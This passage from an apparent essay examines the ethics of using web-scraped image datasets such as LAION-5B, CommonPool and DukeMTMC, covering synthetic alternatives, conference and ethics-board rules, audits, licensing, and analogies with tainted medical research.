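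Developers can also generate pictures instead of collecting them. The people in generated pictures usually do not exist, so there is no one to ask for consent. The dataset need not contain anyone's medical records, holiday photos or home address.

However, a synthetic dataset still depends on the pictures used to train its generator. If Stability AI trained the generator on LAION's data, the photographers whose work LAION listed still receive nothing. Generators can also reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly, so a synthetic dataset may include real people. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed doubted that synthetic pictures could fix gaps in a dataset, since they come from "the same underlying data distribution". For example, a generator trained on few pictures of African kitchens cannot reliably produce more.

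Synthetic pictures seem to help most with explicit content, since they led to less unsafe output than real ones in *No Safe Dose*.

Synthetic captions have a clearer benefit, since they can leave out personal details that appear in web captions. Meyer and colleagues used a model to write theirs partly for this reason. A caption such as "two boys painting a mural" would have left out the boys' names and preschool, which Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B. The team also removed the names of recent artists, because the model might have attributed an old work to a living painter with a similar style. But the captioning model was trained on copyrighted material, and the team knew of none trained only on public-domain works.

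Computer graphics avoids more of these problems. An artist can build a face in three dimensions and render it from many angles and in different light, without training a generator on anyone's photographs. If the artist starts from scans of real people, there may be few enough of them to ask for permission and pay. Rendered images are more useful for training than for testing, because a detector that finds every rendered face may still miss real ones. Xiang and colleagues similarly object that existing bias tests using synthetic data miss the nuances of real settings.

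## Why researchers avoid some datasets, and whether they should

Carefully collected datasets are good enough for many tests and some training, but none is nearly as large as LAION-5B. Researchers who need more pictures, or who want to compare a new result with older ones, have to decide whether to use a scraped dataset with known faults. Some refuse to use one, and their reasons differ widely.

### Reasons for refusing

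| Reason | Example | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Downloading the original LAION-5B, which linked to abuse images | When someone has removed the illegal pictures |
| Civil liability | Copying photographs whose owners have opted out | With permission or under a legal exception |
| Rules of a conference or ethics board | Submitting work on DukeMTMC to a conference that bars it | If the author publishes elsewhere |
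| Not wanting to take part in a wrong | Testing on film of students whose university's conditions the makers broke | If the people filmed agree |
| Doubtful results | Ranking models on a benchmark with many wrong answers | When someone corrects the answers |
| Reputation | Fearing criticism from colleagues or the press | When the critics move on |
| Unavailability | Finding that the download page has gone | When someone offers a copy |

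Of the reasons to avoid a dataset, only the wish not to take part in a wrong reflects concern for the people who appear in the pictures or took them, for their own sake. The other reasons often support the same decision, but not always. A German university may be able to copy photographs under the research exception that protected LAION, so its lawyers might see little copyright risk, but the photographers would still have the same complaint. Conversely, a benchmark of flowers with bad labels is worth avoiding even though it wrongs nobody.

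Downloading less of a dataset also lowers the legal risk, but it may not remove a moral objection. Someone who objects to how DukeMTMC's makers filmed people would object to using even ten frames.

Ciston (2025) warns in a field guide that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and also considers why researchers keep using data they know to be harmful. Even if they don't think the harm is acceptable, they may find the data efficient to use, see their colleagues using it, or have no alternative that is as easy to get.

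Fear for their reputations can discourage researchers from criticizing a dataset as well as from using it. In their audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues wrote that work like theirs attracts heavy criticism from AI academics, which deters others from doing it. They also reported nausea and headaches, and they worked alone, away from their offices, so that colleagues would not see the images. Researchers can avoid these problems by staying away from the subject.

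### What ethics boards and conferences ask

LAION-5B went through some ethical scrutiny. Schuhmann and colleagues report that they wrote to the University of Washington's Human Subjects Division, which oversees the university's research on people. It replied that the project needed no review because the team did not intervene with the people in the pictures and the data was public. They also report that an ethics review at NeurIPS, the conference that published their paper, found no serious ethical issues. A little over a year later, the Stanford team reported the abuse images.

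These are the makers' accounts of both decisions, but the university's answer is easy to understand. American ethics boards mainly oversee research in which scientists interact with people or obtain identifiable private information about them. A picture on an open web page usually falls outside that definition. The university answered a question about the rules for research on people, not about what the dataset contained. Its reasoning also assumes that people have no further claim over information once it is public, which Nissenbaum rejects.

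CommonPool's curators cited both decisions to explain why they had not sought a review. They pointed out that their own precautions were stricter, but acknowledged that nobody had formally reviewed their dataset.

In its 2026 instructions to reviewers, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, encourages authors who use an existing public dataset to check how its creators collected it and whether people consented, but does not require this. The instructions state that the creators are responsible for obtaining ethics approval, and that reviewers should not penalise a paper for not discussing collection or consent.

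Each step is defensible by itself, since it would be wasteful for many research groups to repeat an investigation that a dataset's creators could do once. But this only works if the creators did investigate. CommonPool's users could rely on its curators, who relied on LAION's reviews, and neither of those reviews required anyone to ask the people in the pictures.

Conferences are stricter about withdrawn data. CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 both tell authors not to use DukeMTMC-ReID, though they expect to reject papers for grave ethical problems only in exceptional circumstances.

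The NeurIPS rule applies only to datasets that their makers have withdrawn, so it covers the original LAION-5B but not CommonPool, even though auditors found passports and credit cards in CommonPool. Makers can therefore keep their users by ignoring criticism instead of withdrawing the dataset. Conferences could correct this by judging datasets on the evidence about their contents, whether or not the makers have withdrawn them.

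The NeurIPS code's rules on data cover companies' internal datasets as well as public ones. Under the code, anyone who creates a dataset from real people's data should get their explicit consent or explain why they could not. A curator with billions of pictures can easily give such an explanation. This year NeurIPS (2026) also began requiring new datasets submitted to its datasets track to include a machine-readable description of how they were made and their limitations. This should help later users check new datasets, but not older ones.

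### The "Lena" picture

Journals have been firmest in rejecting a photograph of Lena Forsén, a Swedish model. In 1973 engineers at the University of Southern California scanned her face and bare shoulder from a *Playboy* centrefold to test image-processing software. Researchers then used the picture for decades to compare ways of compressing images. Many women in the field objected to it, and Forsén said in a 2019 documentary that it was time for her to retire from technology as well as from modelling. *Nature Nanotechnology* stopped accepting papers with the picture in 2018, and the IEEE Computer Society, a large publisher of computing research, did the same in April 2024.

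The ban was easy to apply because almost any detailed photograph can replace the Lena picture, and an editor can see at once whether a paper contains it. An editor cannot see training data in the same way, so a ban on LAION-5B would depend on what authors disclosed. Forsén had also posed willingly and been named, whereas most people in a scraped dataset do not know they are in it and so cannot ask for their pictures to be withdrawn.

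### Switching to another dataset

Some authors say they switched datasets for ethical reasons. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, studied how someone could tamper with training data to make an image generator reproduce copyrighted pictures. They had used 3,000 image-text pairs from LAION and a small set of Pokémon pictures. After learning that LAION's data had been taken down over abuse images and that the Pokémon set faced a copyright takedown, they used 60,000 pairs from Kakao Brain's COYO-700M dataset for further experiments. They wrote that they were confident this dataset had no ethical or legal problems.

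According to the same appendix, COYO's makers collected their 747 million pairs much as LAION did, by taking pictures and alt text from web pages. The appendix cites no audit of COYO. If abuse images were as common in COYO as the validated ones were in LAION-5B, about one in 5.8 million, COYO would link to about 130 of them. A sample of 60,000 pairs would then have a 1 percent chance of including at least one, compared with about 0.05 percent for the 3,000 pairs from LAION. These figures are only illustrative, because COYO's filters may have done better or worse than LAION's. They do show that a dataset may have avoided scandal only because nobody has examined it.

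Wang and colleagues also wrote that AI researchers who used LAION's data had widely regarded it as meeting legal and ethical standards. Yet the audit of LAION-400M had reported rape scenes and pornography two years before the takedown. This suggests that withdrawing a dataset gets the attention of researchers who missed or discounted earlier criticism.

Other researchers used Re-LAION-5B, the replacement for LAION-5B. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared generated pictures with 10,000 ordinary web pictures, which came from the research-safe version of Re-LAION because the original LAION-5B was no longer available. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new captioned dataset drawn from Re-LAION-5B. Both groups avoided the links that LAION had removed,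 but they still used scraped pictures.

A third response is to check the data first. PixelProse, a dataset of detailed picture descriptions, took some of its images from CommonPool. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) reports running those images through PhotoDNA, finding 92 matches to known abuse images and removing them all. Some of the matches may have been false, but the check was still far less of a sacrifice than giving up the data, and it caught pictures that CommonPool's filters had apparently missed. Deleting them from PixelProse did not remove the links from CommonPool, so other users would have to repeat the check.

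### Carrying on as before

There is also plenty of evidence that researchers still use faulty data. ImageNet's team recommended in 2019 that people stop using 2,674 of its 2,832 person categories. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues found that Google was still using the unfiltered version to train new models, including EfficientNetV2. A 2021 computer vision contest explicitly allowed entrants to train on it. Recognising everyday objects did not require the person categories, and dropping them would have been much easier than replacing the dataset.

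Many researchers have used pictures of naked people, even though these might seem to call for more caution. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude pictures and found that researchers regularly collected them without consent. Some published the pictures with uncensored faces, and some deliberately collected and shared abusive material. The review included only papers that used nude pictures, so it cannot show how many researchers decided against using them, but it does show that reviewers and editors accepted a good number of these papers. The more than 250 academic works that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection linked to NudeNet also suggest this, although some only cited it.

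Hong and colleagues reported 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets. This figure measures interest rather than the number of users, since one person may download several versions and an automatic script may fetch the same files every time it runs. Most of the downloads also came before the July 2025 press coverage of the privacy audit, so they cannot show that people knew about the résumés and downloaded the data anyway.

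The takedown of LAION-5B is a poor test of whether researchers respond to harm, because it made the dataset notorious and unavailable at the same time. A fall in its use after December 2023 could reflect ethical concerns, fear of prosecution or lack of access. CommonPool would be a better test because its curators left it online after the audit. Someone could count the papers that trained on it in the year before and the year after the audit, adjust for the growth of the field, and treat any drop as avoidance by choice. The count would have to include papers that use models already trained on CommonPool, since researchers can stop downloading a dataset and still depend on it.

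### The argument against use

The moral case for avoiding a dataset can be put in four premises:

1. The makers wronged people when they made the dataset.
2. Anyone who uses it prolongs that wrong or profits from it.
3. An adequate substitute exists.
4. Nobody should prolong or profit from a wrong when an adequate substitute exists.

If all four are true, nobody should use the dataset. The first three vary a good deal from one dataset to another.

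The first premise is clearly true of DukeMTMC, whose makers filmed people in breach of their ethics approval. It is harder to apply to a mixed dataset such as CommonPool. At the rates auditors found, a random sample of 10,000 pairs from CommonPool would include about 1,900 pictures showing faces and about 1,100 with watermarks, and would have about a one in eight chance of including any of the résumés that auditors traced to a real person. Whether the premise holds for a sample of this size therefore depends mostly on whether copying an ordinary public photograph without asking wrongs the person who took it or appears in it. People reasonably disagree about that. The premise is much harder to dispute for the whole dataset, which contains at least 136,000 résumés traceable to real people.

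Whether the second premise is true depends on what the user does with the data. Downloading pictures from a list creates new copies, and publishing a derivative dataset creates many more, but running a finished model creates none. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* argues that researchers who distribute nude pictures collected without consent perpetuate image-based sexual abuse (roughly, creating or sharing intimate pictures of people against their will). A researcher who does this does much the same thing to the woman in the picture as the person who first posted it. Keeping an unviewed copy of a stranger's beach photograph on a university disk does far less harm.

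It is easier to show that researchers profit from a dataset, since they gain from publishing papers based on it. Citing the dataset also gives its makers credit, which may encourage others to collect pictures in the same way. But this harm is indirect, and a paper that reports the dataset's faults could discourage such collection.

The third premise is true of many benchmarks but not of the largest training sets. Even where it is true, a substitute helps only if its makers did not wrong people in the same way, as the switch from LAION to COYO shows, so the researcher has to find out how they collected it.

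| Use | Were people wronged? | Does use prolong it? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a nudity detector on NudeNet | Yes, some of them gravely | Yes, through new copies | Perhaps not, but possessing the abuse images is a crime in most countries |
| Testing a person-tracking method on DukeMTMC-ReID | Yes | Yes, through new copies of people who may be recognisable | Often |
| Training an image generator on Re-LAION | Some people in it, probably | To some extent | Partly, from openly licensed pictures |
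| Training a very large CLIP model on CommonPool | Some people in it | To some extent | Not an open one of that size |
| Auditing CommonPool | Some people in it | Slightly, but it may help to end the wrong | No, because the dataset is what the auditor is studying |

The argument is convincing for the first two uses and does not apply to the last. Researchers disagree about the two in the middle. For an image generator, avoiding other people's photographs seems worth a small loss of quality, at least when the developer intends to sell the result.

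### A comparison with medical research

Doctors have argued for decades about whether to use data from unethical experiments. At the Dachau concentration camp, Nazi doctors kept prisoners in tanks of ice water to study death from cold, and scores of them died. Later hypothermia researchers cited the results. Defenders argued that the data could save lives and that ignoring it would not help the dead, while critics replied that citing it gave the experiments respectability they did not deserve. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the records and concluded that they were too incomplete and inconsistent to rely on, which removed most of the reason for using them.

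The atlas of human anatomy by Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi, is a harder case. Its artists drew at least some of the pictures from the corpses of people the regime had executed. Some surgeons still consult it because its drawings of nerves are more detailed than those in other atlases. Ethicists who accept this use generally ask surgeons to be open about where the drawings came from.

Nothing in an ordinary web-scraped dataset is as grave as these killings, but the arguments have a similar structure. Both cases support checking whether the data is any good before debating whether it is ethical to use, since a benchmark with many wrong answers may not be worth the debate. They also suggest that the size of the benefit matters. Saving a patient's nerve is a much better reason to use tainted material than gaining half a point on a leaderboard.

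The comparison also supports the critics of scraped datasets in one respect. New copies of Pernkopf's atlas cannot put its victims in further danger, but most people in LAION-5B are presumably still alive. A stranger can use a caption to find them, and they can still ask curators to stop distributing their pictures. The wrong done to them is much smaller than the wrong done to Pernkopf's victims, but it is still going on, and people who use the dataset can add to it.

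### Audits and secret datasets

Auditors need access to the data they criticise. For example, *Who's in and who's out?* could measure what a CLIP filter removes only because CommonPool's curators released the pool before applying any CLIP filter. Researchers are still doing such audits. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the model LAION used to choose attractive pictures for the dataset Stability AI used to pretrain the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines bias by age, gender, race and emotion.

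This is a good reason for auditors to use a faulty dataset, and NeurIPS accepts it. It does not justify using the same data to train a product. Nor does it require the makers to give the data to everyone, since they could approve auditors case by case. But the makers would then be deciding who may criticise them, so an outside body would be better placed to approve auditors.

Birhane and colleagues also defend openness as a check on large companies. They think companies that filter their data automatically almost certainly have the same problems as LAION, and they praise LAION for letting outsiders see data that had been hidden. Withdrawing a dataset ends that access without changing the companies' datasets. LAION offered no version of LAION-5B from December 2023 to August 2024, while OpenAI and Google kept their datasets.

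Avoiding open datasets can also make researchers more dependent on closed ones. A researcher who refuses to use LAION's data but builds on OpenAI's CLIP is still relying on 400 million scraped images, and can't find out what they show. NeurIPS's rules formally cover such data, but reviewers can't inspect it.

The objection is much stronger against withdrawing a dataset than against not using it. If every university stopped training on CommonPool but it stayed online, auditors could still study it. A company may be doing something worse in secret, but that does not justify what a researcher does in public. Birhane and colleagues conclude instead that independent auditors should be able to examine companies' datasets and publish what they find. Until that happens, a researcher who avoids open scraped data for moral reasons should, to be consistent, also avoid models trained on secret scraped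 data. That is a much greater sacrifice, because it rules out most of the leading models.

### Comparing results with older work

Researchers who develop a new method need to show that it beats earlier ones, and the earlier scores may exist only for a withdrawn dataset. Kellenberger acknowledges this need in a help page for CVPR authors, and it is real for a small benchmark such as DukeMTMC-ReID, where everyone tests on the same pictures. Often, though, researchers can run the older methods on a newer benchmark, which takes computing time but doesn't use anyone's face without permission. The exception is methods whose code was never released.

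Comparability with earlier results is a weaker defence of datasets distributed as lists of URLs, because the pictures at those URLs keep disappearing. Two groups that download the same list a few years apart train on different sets of pictures. Their results are comparable only if the missing pictures have little effect, in which case removing a few million harmful ones would probably have little effect too.

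### Does one user make a difference?

The usual argument for avoiding a dataset that has already been downloaded two million times is that one researcher's refusal could tip a larger decision. Suppose a contest's organisers will replace a dataset once 100 groups refuse to use it, and a researcher thinks the number of other groups refusing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 199. There is then a 1 in 200 chance that exactly 99 others refuse and that this researcher's refusal makes the difference. If replacing the dataset would spare thousands of people harm, that chance is worth some inconvenience.

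The answer fails when the researcher knows that hardly anyone else objects. If only three groups have refused to use a dataset, a fourth refusal almost certainly changes nothing. A conference can solve this problem better than an individual because its rule applies to everyone, so nobody is at a competitive disadvantage for following it.

Some harms do not depend on how many copies of an image already exist. Someone who refuses to download an abuse image, for example, spares the victim one more exposure. People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to consequences, as a doctor might decline to cite the Dachau experiments while knowing that others will. That choice is reasonable, but it gives them little ground for criticising colleagues who disagree about an ordinary street photograph.

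### Restricting a dataset instead of withdrawing it

Birhane and colleagues, who audited LAION-400M, did not want LAION to withdraw the dataset. They called retraction "the path of least resistance" and often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and copies keep circulating. They asked LAION to keep the dataset open to researchers under a stricter licence that would limit its use outside research. LAION had released its table under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with credit, and left users to deal with the copyright in the pictures. The auditors saw this as passing responsibility to others.

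Their proposal has held up in some ways, since LAION later put similar conditions on Re-LAION-5B. But the auditors made it in 2021, before anyone had confirmed abuse images in LAION's data. No licence can make it lawful for a university to hold such images, so LAION had to take the data down until it had removed the links it could identify.

A licence also works only if someone enforces it, as the commercial use of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M showed. LAION would have had to identify violators and sue them, which a small non-profit could seldom afford. Even a perfectly enforced research licence would leave people's pictures in the dataset, and the auditors acknowledged that their proposal did not address those people's rights.

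The auditors also asked whether an organisation should collect or release a dataset that it cannot clean. LAION had estimated that each $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. At the price paid for relabelling ImageNet, one human judgement per pair would cost about $19 million, nearly 4,000 times as much. Requiring curators to check what they publish would therefore stop most non-profits from publishing datasets this large. The auditors recognised that such a rule might reserve the largest datasets for companies rich enough to clean them, and left the question open.
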